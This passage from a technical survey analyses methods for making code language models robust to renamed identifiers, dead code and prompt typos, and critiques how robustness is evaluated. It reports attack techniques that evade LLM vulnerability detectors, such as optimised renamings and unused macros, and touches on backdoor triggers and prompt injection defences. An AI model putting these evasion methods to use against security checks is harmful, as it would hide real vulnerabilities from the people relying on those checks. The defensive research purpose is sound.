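The test sets contain only programs that the model got wrong, so accuracy without steering is zero. The table shows the percentage of errors that steering corrected in StarCoderBase-1B. The random vector is a control to check whether any disturbance would help.

| Edits | Python, Python vector | Python, TypeScript vector | Python, random vector | TypeScript, TypeScript vector | TypeScript, Python vector | TypeScript, random vector |
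|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| Rename types | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Remove annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Rename types and variables | 56 | 38 | 13 | 49 | 55 | 9 |
| Rename types, remove annotations | 60 | 60 | 11 | 63 | 64 | 11 |
| Rename variables, remove annotations | 39 | 26 | 18 | 30 | 36 | 22 |
| All edits | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

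Steering corrected most errors caused by renamed types but few of those caused by renamed variables. For variables in TypeScript, it corrected 29% of errors and the random vector corrected 26%, a difference that could be due to chance with 539 test programs. The benefit was clearer in the larger StarCoderBase-7B, where steering corrected 26% of these errors and the random vector 9% in TypeScript, compared with 20% and 11% in Python. In both models, steering left at least 70% of the errors from renamed variables uncorrected.

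Random vectors probably correct some errors because of how Lucchetti and Guha chose the programs. The edits stop at the first mistake, so many programs are likely borderline cases, where a small push in almost any direction can change the answer. Lucchetti and Guha suggest instead that the disturbance activates backup mechanisms in the network.

Vectors transferred well between languages when the edits renamed types. When the edits renamed variables, the Python vector corrected fewer TypeScript errors than the random vector did. The evidence that both languages share a representation of types therefore comes mainly from edits other than variable renaming.

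In a later version of the work, *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) tested five models with one to seven billion weights. In TypeScript, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the errors from all edits combined and up to 80% of those from renamed types. Each test set had 100 programs, so the sampling error is about five percentage points. The figures are also slightly optimistic because they come from the layers that performed best on those same test programs.

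Steering almost always did better than putting two example tasks with their answers in the prompt, but the comparison favours steering, which used hundreds of pairs. Steering worked less well when the model's first answer was imprecise but acceptable to the type checker, such as `dict` instead of `Config`, so some of the remaining "errors" are usable answers. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, a higher share of such answers went with a lower share of errors corrected (correlation -0.69).

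Each vector was tested only on the kind of edit used to build it, so the results do not show whether a vector for renamed types would help with renamed variables. One vector can cover several kinds of edit if the pairs include them all, as the last row of the table shows. The tests also leave out programs that the model already gets right. Suppose the model makes errors on 40 of 100 edited programs. A vector that corrects half of those errors gains 20 right answers, but if it also causes errors on a fifth of the other 60 programs, it loses 12. Robust accuracy therefore can't be calculated from the share of errors corrected without also knowing how many new errors the vector causes.

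### Why one vector does not suit every input

Results outside code suggest the loss could be substantial. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering produced the intended change on average but moved 29% to 43% of individual inputs in the opposite direction. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired hidden states pointed in similar directions, which may explain the results on code. If renaming a type changes the hidden state in much the same way each time, while the effect of renaming a variable depends on its name and role, an average of the differences would describe only the effect of renaming types. Lucchetti and Guha could test this with the pairs they already have.

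A steering vector also has to work on prompts unlike those used to build it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering had weaker effects on two chat models when the prompts contained extra instructions. Steering can also fail because the model does not represent the relevant concept at all for a given prompt. This was the most common type of failure in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), at 30% to 90% depending on the model family. If renaming identifiers makes a program truly ambiguous to a model, there may be no representation of the program's meaning for a fixed vector to strengthen.

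Later work on code has mostly used steering to control what a model writes. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) shifted three models towards a chosen programming language or library, sometimes against the instructions in the prompt, but stronger steering could lower the quality of the code. Researchers have also steered models towards safer code. According to *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), it remains unclear whether such steering transfers from one type of vulnerability to another. A similar question remains open about kinds of edit.

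### Replacing hidden states to find the sensitive layer

Small changes to an English request can also change the code a model writes. *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with CodeLlama-7b. Asked for a function that returns "2^n modulo p", the model correctly wrote `pow(2, n, p)`. When the request contained the misspellings "mmodulo" and "numerixs", it incorrectly wrote `(n * 2) % p`.

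Their method, CREME, starts by looking for the layer where a correction would help most. It needs an original prompt, a perturbed version of it, and tests for the generated code. For each layer $\ell$, it runs the model on the perturbed prompt but replaces the hidden state at every token position $t$ with the one from the original prompt:

$$h_\ell^{\text{pert}}(t) \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(t)$$

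The model then generates code from these replaced states, and CREME measures how often the code passes the tests. With $\text{Acc}_\ell$ for this pass rate, the share of the loss that the replacement repairs is:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\text{Acc}_\ell - \text{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{orig}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}$$

If the pass rate is 80% for the original prompt, 20% for the misspelled one and 65% after replacement at layer 17, then $R_{17} = 45/60 = 0.75$. CREME selects the layer with the highest value. If several layers tie, it takes the one where the hidden states for the two prompts differ most.

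Replacing the hidden states at every position makes it hard to distinguish between layers. If both prompts have the same number of tokens, the layers above the replacement receive the same input as they would from the original prompt. The misspelling then can't affect the first generated token, whichever layer CREME tests. Only later tokens can differ, because in the lower layers they still depend on the misspelled prompt. Ties may be common, so the rule for breaking them could favour later layers, since hidden states tend to grow in magnitude as they pass through a network.

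CREME mostly selected middle and later layers. In CodeLlama-7b, which has 32 layers, it chose layers 28 and 30 in more than 40% of cases. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28, it chose layer 17 most often. But editing a randomly chosen middle layer instead kept about 80% of CREME's benefit, so finding the exact layer matters only moderately.

### Training one matrix with CREME

CREME then trains the output matrix of the selected layer's MLP and leaves all other weights unchanged. Let $h^{\text{orig}}$ be the hidden states for the original prompt before training. As training changes the matrix, let $h^{\text{pert}}$ and $h^{\text{new}}$ be the current hidden states for the perturbed and original prompts. The loss has two parts:

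$$L = \underbrace{\text{MSE}(h^{\text{pert}}, h^{\text{orig}})}_{\text{alignment}} + \lambda \, \underbrace{\text{MSE}(h^{\text{new}}, h^{\text{orig}})}_{\text{preservation}}$$

MSE is the mean squared distance between two sets of hidden states, over $n$ token positions:

$$\text{MSE}(a, b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert a_i - b_i \rVert^2$$

The alignment loss moves the perturbed prompt's hidden states towards those of the original. The preservation loss, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, discourages changes to how the model processes the original prompt. Training takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss does not improve for three steps in a row. It needs no reference solution because the target is the original prompt's hidden states.

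Comparing hidden states position by position is awkward when a misspelling changes the number of tokens. The software pads the shorter prompt on the left, so tokens after the misspelling line up, but each token before it is paired with a neighbour of its counterpart.

Liu and colleagues edited the model using one pair of prompts, then tested it on other tasks with the same kind of perturbation. They repeated this with each task in turn as the training example. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. The score, Pass@1, is the share of generated programs that pass all the tests on the first attempt. The table shows averages calculated from their results for two models, two benchmarks and two kinds of perturbation: missing prepositions, and misspellings that combine deleted letters with keyboard typos.

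| Method | What it does | Average Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, perturbed prompts | | 23.4 |
| Self-Denoising | The model cleans up the prompt before answering it | 17.6 |
| DINM | Edits one layer using a reference solution | 26.7 |
| ROME | Makes a smaller edit to one layer, also with a reference solution | 29.5 |
| LoRA | Trains small added modules to align hidden states | 33.9 |
| CREME | Trains one matrix to align hidden states | 37.3 |
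| No defence, original prompts | | 68.7 |

The headline result, a 63% gain in Pass@1, is an average of relative gains that range from 38% to 108% across the eight settings. In absolute terms, Pass@1 rose by 14 points, which closed about 31% of the gap between perturbed and original prompts. CREME was 3.4 points ahead of LoRA on average, but LoRA did better in one setting.

The test included only prompts whose pass rate had fallen by at least 30 points. This filter makes the effect of the edit easier to see but exaggerates the problem for ordinary users. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations lowered performance by about 5% on average across whole benchmarks. Recovering 30% of such a loss would raise the overall score by only about 1.5%.

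Across all 20 kinds of perturbation, a single pair recovered an average of 30% of the lost accuracy on other tasks, and the average was positive for every kind. Recovery was lowest for rephrased sentences, at 16%, and exceeded 30% for many kinds of misspelling and other word-level changes. A typo disturbs a few tokens in a similar way each time, whereas two rephrasings may have little in common. Recovery was also higher on MBPP (38% for CodeLlama-7b and 35% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) than on HumanEval (24% for both), which has longer and more varied prompts.

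The edits hardly affected performance on unmodified prompts. Liu and colleagues checked 40 edited models for each combination of model and benchmark, and the average change in Pass@1 ranged from -0.22 to +0.68 points. They tested one edit at a time, so a model with separate edits for all 20 kinds of perturbation might lose more.

All of these perturbations change the English request. CREME could in principle use a pair of programs that differ only in a variable name, since it only needs two inputs that should lead to the same result. But a generator may have to reproduce the new name, so making the hidden states identical would remove information it needs.

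### Steering attention towards relevant code

A model predicting a program's output can miss the important statements among dead code and meaningless names. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) use program analysis to find these statements and increase the model's attention to them. Their tool, CodeSteer, leaves the whole program in the input, unlike methods that cut a program down to a slice.

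CodeSteer looks for program elements that both depend on the input and affect the output. Take this function with the input `n`:

```java
int sum(int n) {
    int total = 0, noise = 7;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        total += i;
        noise++;
    }
    return total;
}
```

The statement `noise++` depends on `n` but doesn't affect the result. It depends on `n` because the loop condition controls how often it runs. The starting value of `total` affects the result but doesn't depend on `n`. The condition `i < n`, the update `i++`, the statement `total += i` and the `return` both depend on `n` and affect the result, so they form the slice. CodeSteer finds these connections with Joern, a program-analysis tool that LLMxCPG also uses.

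CodeSteer gives each token $k$ a relevance $p(k)$, which is high for tokens in the slice. The relevances add up to 1. If $A(k)$ is the share of attention that the model would normally give to token $k$, the new share is:

$$\tilde{A}(k) = \frac{A(k)\,(p(k) + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}{\sum_j A(j)\,(p(j) + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps irrelevant tokens from losing all their attention. Suppose a dead-code token gets 0.5 of the attention and two tokens in the slice get 0.3 and 0.2. With relevances of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the attention shares become 0.14, 0.51 and 0.34.

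CodeSteer does this only while the model generates its answer, and only in some of the later layers. In those layers, it steers the quarter or so of attention heads that already attend most to the slice. As the answer grows, it can also give more weight to recently generated tokens so that the model can follow its own reasoning.

### How much accuracy CodeSteer recovers

Rong and colleagues tested four models on the Java versions of HumanEval-X (1,922 questions) and CruxEval-X (1,378 questions). Each question asks whether a check such as `s.vowelsCount("ACEDY") == 3` is true or false. They obfuscated the programs by renaming identifiers, inserting dead code, rearranging the control flow, or routing calls through extra functions. These are larger changes than renaming one variable. The table shows the average accuracy on the first attempt.

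| Benchmark | Model | Original (%) | Obfuscated (%) | Obfuscated and steered (%) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.49 | 64.01 | 77.38 | 107.1 |
| HumanEval-X | DeepSeek-6.7B | 77.74 | 68.29 | 74.89 | 69.8 |
| HumanEval-X | Qwen2.5-14B | 94.63 | 85.31 | 93.54 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval-X | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.31 | 80.18 | 87.34 | 70.7 |
| CruxEval-X | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.11 | 71.40 | 80.43 | 77.1 |
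| CruxEval-X | DeepSeek-6.7B | 78.98 | 66.93 | 70.25 | 27.6 |
| CruxEval-X | Qwen2.5-14B | 92.14 | 86.48 | 91.07 | 81.1 |
| CruxEval-X | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 91.56 | 81.11 | 86.19 | 48.6 |

Steering improved accuracy on obfuscated code in every case. Random guessing would score 50%, so Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing when its accuracy on HumanEval-X fell from 76.5% to 64.0%. The share of the loss that steering recovered doesn't depend on the chance level, because subtracting 50 from all three accuracies doesn't change the differences between them. Rong and colleagues also report how often at least one of three attempts was right, but three random guesses would score 87.5% on that measure, and Qwen2.5-7B scored only 88.8% on the original HumanEval-X code.

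Renamed identifiers account for about 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's average gain on HumanEval-X. Renaming alone lowered its accuracy from 76.5% to 40.2%, and steering raised it to 78.3%. Because the questions are true-or-false, a model that could not understand the code should still get about half of them right. The lower score suggests that the model was systematically misled or often failed to give a usable answer. Malformed outputs were much more common among its wrong answers than among its right ones, so some of the improvement may come from answering in the required form. On CruxEval-X, the same renaming lowered accuracy only from 83.1% to 74.5%, and steering raised it to 85.5%.

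In both cases, the model was more accurate on renamed code with steering than on the original code without it. Steering might therefore improve the model's reasoning on any code, as well as repair the damage from obfuscation. Among Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers, the share with an explanation of at least 20 tokens was 65.0% on original code, 70.8% on obfuscated code and 76.3% on obfuscated code with steering. Testing steering on the original code would separate the two effects, but Rong and colleagues do not report such a test.

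Telling the model in the prompt which tokens to focus on was less reliable than steering. It recovered 72.7% of the performance Qwen2.5-7B had lost on CruxEval-X, almost as much as steering did, but lowered DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on HumanEval-X from 80.2% to 68.0%.

In a second task, models predict the sequence of statements that a program executes, which avoids the problem of lucky guesses. Answers are scored by their F1 overlap with the true sequence. Obfuscation lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 2.0 to 4.0 points, and steering recovered 49% to 80% of the loss, or 1.6 to 3.0 points. These gains are small in absolute terms but in the same direction as the true-or-false results.

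CodeSteer also helped with some kinds of obfuscation outside the main test. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy from 63.8% to 71.3% on programs with misleading branches that never run, and from 67.5% to 74.6% on programs with rewritten loops. It made no useful difference when the obfuscation swapped the two branches of an `if` or replaced `a + b` with an equivalent such as `(a ^ b) + 2 * (a & b)`. Such edits alter a single expression, and directing attention to the right statement does not help if the model misinterprets it. Each kind of obfuscation was tested on only 20 programs, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

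### What each method must know beforehand

The three methods solve different tasks, and no published work appears to compare them on the same one. They also need different information, which limits where each could be used:

| Method | Needed to prepare the correction | Needed for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Hundreds of program pairs with a known kind of edit | A reason to expect that kind of edit |
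| CREME | One prompt, its perturbed twin and tests for the code | Nothing further, if the edit stays in the model |
| CodeSteer | A small set of programs for choosing attention heads | A program that Joern can analyse and a known output to trace |

Activation steering requires guessing what has happened to the input. A programmer who receives a file containing a variable named `tmp` cannot tell whether the author chose that name or someone renamed the variable later. The steering vector would therefore have to be safe to use on all files, including those the model already handles correctly.

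CREME needs the clean version of a perturbed prompt only once. The hidden-state replacement it uses to find the layer to edit would repair far more of the damage than the trained matrix does, but it cannot serve as a defence, because anyone who has the clean prompt can simply give that to the model. CREME's edit repairs part of the damage when no clean version is available, provided that the perturbation is similar to the one the edit was trained on.

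CodeSteer doesn't need a twin or the name of the obfuscation, so it is the best suited of the three to unfamiliar edits. But it depends on program analysis, which often fails on longer programs. When Rong and colleagues tried 820 contest programs of 300 to 600 lines, Joern could slice only 152. On those, obfuscation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 36.0% to 33.9%, and steering raised it to 35.8%. As with LLMxCPG, dead code that appears to affect the output can end up in the slice. CodeSteer also needs the relevant output to be specified. That output is clear when the question is whether a check is true, but a model searching a whole repository for an unknown vulnerability has no such starting point.

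## When a measured gain overstates robustness

Researchers who test a defence on perturbed programs usually find that fewer predictions change. To conclude that the model is robust, they have to assume four more things:

1. The search was strong enough to find most of the harmful edits that exist.
2. The edits in the test resemble those the model will meet in use.
3. The edited programs are valid, and natural enough for someone to submit them unnoticed.
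4. A model that changes its predictions less often is a better model.

Published work contains cases where each of these assumptions fails.

### Gradient masking

A search for adversarial inputs can fail because the model has no weakness to find or because nothing guides the search towards the weakness it has. Gradient masking is the second case, where a defence hides the gradients that would guide the search but leaves the weakness in place.

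Take a classifier with two labels, and let $m$ be the lead of the correct label's score over the other. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its slope has size $1/(1 + e^{m})$. Now multiply all the classifier's scores by 10:

| Classifier | Lead | Confidence | Slope of the loss | Confidence after a renaming halves the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Scores multiplied by 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 0.99995 |

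Multiplying the scores changes no prediction, so every renaming that fooled the original classifier also fools the new one. But the gradient is now almost zero, so it gives little guidance to a search that relies on it. MHM and ALERT don't use gradients, but they have the same problem because they look for renamings that lower the model's confidence. A renaming that takes them halfway to success now lowers that confidence by less than 0.0001.

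Image classification provides a historical case with a close parallel to pruning. An information bottleneck trains a network to compress its input $X$ into a representation $Z$ that keeps what is needed to predict the label $Y$ and drops the rest:

$$\min \; -I(Z, Y) + \beta \, I(Z, X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression. Earlier studies reported that such networks could withstand attacks better than adversarially trained ones, with no loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) retested these networks with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*.

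One test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used a simple one-step attack that could change each pixel by half the brightness range, enough to turn every image solid grey. Against a good attack of that size, no classifier should do better than guessing, which scores 10%. The compressed networks scored higher, so the attack must have been following misleading gradients. A 40-step attack with smaller changes reduced their accuracy to zero when it was restarted from enough random points.

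On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks had higher accuracy under a standard attack than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained network. A stronger set of attacks, some of which used the differences between label scores instead of the usual loss, reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. Results for the networks with bottlenecks varied widely with the random seed, and the best reached 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks improve on no defence.

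They also built a toy problem with two input features. The sign of the first always gave the label, and its size ranged up to 10. The second had the right sign only 90% of the time and never exceeded 1 in size. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature, but the trained model also used the second, so an attacker could exploit it with a shift of 1. A penalty on information therefore doesn't guarantee that a network ignores an unnecessary input, whereas pruning does if it deletes every path from that input.

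Unreliable gradients also affect code models that nobody has tried to defend. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested six language models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. They optimised the text of their edits either on the target model or on a different model. When the target was the detector CodeAstra, one kind of edit hid 16.62% of the vulnerabilities it had found if the text was optimised on CodeAstra itself, and 42.59% if the text came from the other model, although optimising on the target should work better. Renaming did succeed more often when optimised on CodeAstra, at 85.41% compared with 4.72% for names taken from the other model. Testing with only one of the two methods would therefore have made CodeAstra look resistant to an edit that often fools it.

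### Attacks designed against the defence

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, notes that many academic evaluations use attacks that ignore the defence. A resourceful attacker who knows the defence would use an adaptive attack, which is optimised against it.

Sun and colleagues did this for adversarial fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on all five of their kinds of edit, then optimised new attacks against the trained model. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

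| Edit | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.01 | 0.16 |
| Disabled preprocessor block | 99.03 | 0.00 |
| Unused macro | 65.46 | 16.91 |
| Dead branch | 86.66 | 68.20 |
| Renaming | 43.49 | 89.56 |

After training, renaming attacks worked about twice as well as before, but a test with only comments and disabled blocks would have shown an almost perfect defence. The number of vulnerabilities the model found under all five attacks rose from about 2 to about 48 out of 5,000, while the share it found in unmodified code fell from 31.04% to 24.72%.

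Voting over renamed copies also did much worse in Sun and colleagues' tests than in Han and colleagues' tests of EnBecome. It lowered the success rate of attacks using optimised names by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points. This may be partly because Sun and colleagues used five copies with at most two renamings each, fewer of both than EnBecome uses. Optimised names may also remain effective after small changes more often than the names ALERT finds.

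MHM and ALERT are partly adaptive when they query the defended model, because they respond to its outputs, but they don't target the way the defence works. An attack designed against EnBecome could search for names that still mislead the model after a few random character edits. One designed against CodeSteer could add dead code that appears to affect the output, so that CodeSteer directs attention to it.

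No published evaluation of SPACE, CoDefense, EnBecome, CREME or CodeSteer appears to include an adaptive attack. *CodeSentinel* (2026), which addresses the related problem of malicious instructions hidden in code, tests its defence against three adaptive attacks, each aimed at a different component.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) presents a defence against hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data. The defence reconstructs triggers up to a set length, so the evaluation used longer ones. The defence worked on these too, but less well as they grew. With a ten-token trigger, the attack still succeeded 9.16% of the time on clone detection.

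### Two opposite results for UniXcoder

UniXcoder is an encoder with about 126 million parameters, whose pre-training included contrastive learning and syntax trees. According to Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, its performance dropped by an average of only 0.1% when they rewrote the test programs. A year earlier, Du, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*, had found that its F1 score collapsed under attack:

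| Test | F1 on DiverseVul | F1 on ReVeal |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified code | 67.27 | 59.57 |
| Random dead code | 37.78 | 31.94 |
| Renaming with MHM | 24.97 | 20.48 |
| Renaming with WIR-Random | 4.42 | 2.18 |

WIR-Random first ranks the identifiers by how much each affects the prediction, then replaces them in that order with names from a random pool.

The two studies used similar training settings but different data and edits:

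| | Li and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 10,862 functions from PrimeVul | 23,078 functions from Devign and DiverseVul |
| Split | By date, within each type of vulnerability | Random for DiverseVul, standard for Devign |
| Vulnerable share in training | 50% | 50% |
| Vulnerable share in testing | 3% | 50% |
| Main measure | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
| Edits | Four structural rewrites, one place at a time | Searched renamings and random dead code |

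On unmodified code, Li and colleagues' classifier correctly labeled 77.67% of the vulnerable functions and 71.57% of the safe ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, the same rates would give an F1 of about 75, compared with 67 for the earlier classifier on DiverseVul. The classifiers therefore differed in quality, but by much less than the 42 points that the earlier one lost under MHM.

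The different edits probably explain most of the contrast between the two studies. Li and colleagues applied fixed rules, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, without searching for the version that hurt the model most. They attribute UniXcoder's stability to its contrastive pre-training, but the model in the earlier study had the same pre-training, which evidently gave little protection against names found by such a search.

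Even random dead code lowered the earlier classifier's score by 28 to 30 points, so the strength of the search isn't the only difference. The loss of familiar names alone doesn't explain the drop either. When Li and colleagues replaced identifiers and strings with placeholders such as `VAR0`, balanced accuracy fell by only 1% on average across the models they tested. Misleading names seem to do far more harm than neutral ones. Neither study ran both sets of edits on a single classifier, which would show how much the data contributed.

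The F1 scores also need careful interpretation because a program that labels everything "vulnerable" gets an F1 of 66.7 on a test set that is half vulnerable, and no edit to the input code can lower it. UniXcoder scored barely above that on unmodified DiverseVul code and below it on ReVeal.

### Kinds of edit missing from the test

A model can resist most kinds of edit and still have one serious weakness, so a test that omits that kind of edit can greatly overstate its robustness. When Sun and colleagues attacked StarCoder2-15B with text optimised on another model, four of their five kinds of edit succeeded on at most 4% of the vulnerabilities the model had detected. The fifth, an unused macro, succeeded on 86.83%.

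Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, devised a test for defences that learn from rewritten programs. They train a detector on programs changed by one transformation $t_k$ and test it on programs changed by a different one, $t_j$. With $N$ transformations, the average effect is:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{k} \sum_{j \neq k} \left[ S(M_k, t_j(D)) - S(M, D) \right]$$

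Here $S$ is the score, $D$ the test set, $M$ the ordinary detector and $M_k$ the one trained with $t_k$. The experiments covered 11 transformations and six detectors based on language models. When training and testing used the same transformation, training recovered 69.0% of the lost performance on one dataset and 66.2% on another. When the transformations differed, training increased the performance loss by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively.

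This is a harder test than the one in InvPT's evaluation, which used new combinations of the training operators. ZigZag did better on unseen transformations, but those transformations came from the same tool as the ones used in training.

### Unnatural names

An attack can also be too easy to spot. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to rate the names in over 50,000 successful renaming attacks from 1 (clearly unnatural) to 5 (like an experienced programmer's code). One attack that changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and `copy` to `create` got a 2. The average rating was 1.16 for MHM and 1.94 for ALERT. Mu and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the examples from leading attacks are detectable.

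That figure probably overstates how many altered programs a reviewer would catch, because the prompt gave GPT-4 both the original and altered programs and labeled each, while a real reviewer has only the altered one. GPT-4 also agreed least with human raters on ALERT, where agreement matters most. Their scores matched exactly 49% of the time for ALERT, compared with 86% for MHM, though 90% of the ALERT scores were within one point of each other.

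Unnatural examples distort robustness scores whether they are counted or discarded. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of inputs and a reviewer would reject 80% of the successful examples. Only 10% of inputs then have an attack that passes review. But an attacker who expected a review would keep searching for better names, so the true figure could be anywhere between 10% and 50%.

The second distortion is that a defence's measured gain may not carry over to plausible names if the defence helps mainly against names like `swapBlace`. Evaluators can check this by reporting the success rate separately for examples that reviewers accept. In an automated security check with no human review, however, unnatural names are no obstacle, so the original success rate is the relevant one.

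Mu and colleagues used the observation to build a defence called EP-Shield, a seven-billion-parameter model that detects and replaces suspicious names. In vulnerability detection, it restored the right answer for 95.93% of successful renaming attacks on CodeBERT, compared with 92.22% for adversarial fine-tuning. In code summarisation, the figures were 91.08% and 74.74%. EP-Shield also restored the right answer for 87% to 99.5% of the vulnerability-detection examples from RNNS, an attack absent from its training.

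But the attacks had targeted the models without EP-Shield, so these figures don't show what happens when an attacker looks for names that EP-Shield accepts. Used as a detector with a threshold of 2, EP-Shield also wrongly flagged 3.91% of unmodified programs in the vulnerability dataset. If one function in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught 96% of them, then out of every 100,000 functions it would flag 96 attacks and about 3,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

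### Edits that must change the prediction

Some small edits turn a safe program into a dangerous one. This function sets ten numbers to zero:

```c
void clear(void)
{
    int a[10], n = 10;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        a[i] = 0;
}
```

If `i < n` becomes `i <= n`, the loop also writes to `a[10]`, which is past the end of the array, so a vulnerability detector must change its answer. That edit replaces one token, while renaming `n` to `count` replaces two and should leave the answer the same. A model therefore can't use the number of edited tokens to decide which edits to ignore.

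A model has excessive invariance if its prediction stays the same when the correct answer changes. Tests that only use edits that don't change the correct answer cannot detect this, and a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score on them.

*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) introduces VIPer, a test that edits programs with known flaws in two ways, one that keeps the flaw and one that removes it. For example, if a program copies more bytes into a buffer than it can hold, one edit makes the buffer even smaller and the other makes it large enough.

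They tested five detectors on ten common types of flaw in C and C++. On average, the prediction wrongly changed after about 2% of the edits that kept a flaw, but wrongly stayed the same after about 84% of the edits that removed it. The table shows the results for off-by-one errors, the type closest to the `i <= n` example.

| Detector | Prediction kept when the flaw remains (%) | Prediction changed when the flaw is gone (%) |
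|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | 98.20 | 48.84 |
| SySeVR | 96.92 | 20.63 |
| ReVeal | 98.18 | 19.51 |
| DeepWukong | 99.63 | 5.30 |
| LineVul | 100.00 | 0.00 |

A conventional robustness test would rank LineVul first and DeepWukong second, although they were the worst at recognising a repair. LineVul also wasn't stable under every harmless edit. When Das and colleagues replaced identifiers with placeholders, its precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) fell by about 68 points, which shows that it depended on names.

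VIPer's headline measure, the satisfaction rate, is the share of all edits for which the detector gives the desired result. Because it combines edits that keep a flaw with edits that remove it, a high rate can hide a failure to recognise repairs. If 90 of 100 edits keep the flaw, a detector that never changes its answer scores 90%. DeepWukong's satisfaction rate averaged 88% across four types of buffer overflow, yet the detector recognised only 5% to 48% of the repairs.

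A stricter measure requires the model to be right about every version of the same program. Let $P(x)$ contain $x$ and its harmless edits, let $H(x)$ contain at least one edit that changes the correct label, and let $y(x')$ be the correct label of version $x'$:

$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{|\{x \in D : f(x') = y(x') \text{ for all } x' \in P(x) \cup H(x)\}|}{|D|}$$

A constant answer scores zero, because it must be wrong about either $x$ or one of the edits in $H(x)$.

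VIPer's programs come from SARD, a collection that includes many artificial examples, so its exact percentages may not apply to ordinary software. Risse and Böhme found the same weakness in real projects. They collected 26,200 C functions, half vulnerable and half the repaired versions of those functions. Six detectors trained on ordinary data were on average less accurate than random guessing at telling the vulnerable functions from the repaired ones.

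The same problem complicates a more recent result from Sun and colleagues, who define complete resistance as the share of initially detected vulnerabilities that a model still detects under each of their five attacks. GPT-5-mini reached 55.96%, while the other five models reached at most 13%. But it also labelled 54% of safe functions as vulnerable, and a detector that labelled everything as vulnerable would have a complete resistance of 100%. Part of GPT-5-mini's apparent robustness may therefore come from a tendency to label code as vulnerable.

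### What a convincing evaluation would report

No published defence that refines a code model's representation appears to come with all of the following measurements:

1. **Accuracy before and after the attack.** Both figures should cover the same inputs, with the score of a constant answer for comparison. Abstentions need a separate count.
2. **The worst result for each input.** Individual attacks fooled GPT-5-mini on 11% to 28% of the vulnerabilities it had found, but at least one of the five succeeded on 44%.
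3. **An attack on the defence itself.** The evaluators should increase the number of attempts until the success rate stops rising, and also try examples optimised on other models. A certified radius can replace this search only for the edits that its proof covers.
4. **Edits unlike those used in training.** These should include whole kinds of edit that the training left out, and changes taken from real commit histories.
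5. **Validity and naturalness.** Sun and colleagues compiled 1,434 of their functions and found that 90.9% of the renamed versions still compiled, and they counted the rest as failed attacks. Passing the program's own tests would be stronger evidence. Reviewers should judge the names without access to the original.
6. **Edits that change the correct answer.** The evaluation should report how often the model responds correctly to these, separately from its stability under harmless edits.
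7. **The effect of the representation alone.** This requires a comparison model with the same training data, loss and computing time but without the change to the representation.
8. **Variation between runs.** When Sun and colleagues repeated one renaming attack on Llama-3.1-8B with three different sets of functions for the optimisation, the success rate averaged 31.1% with a standard deviation of 11.3 points.
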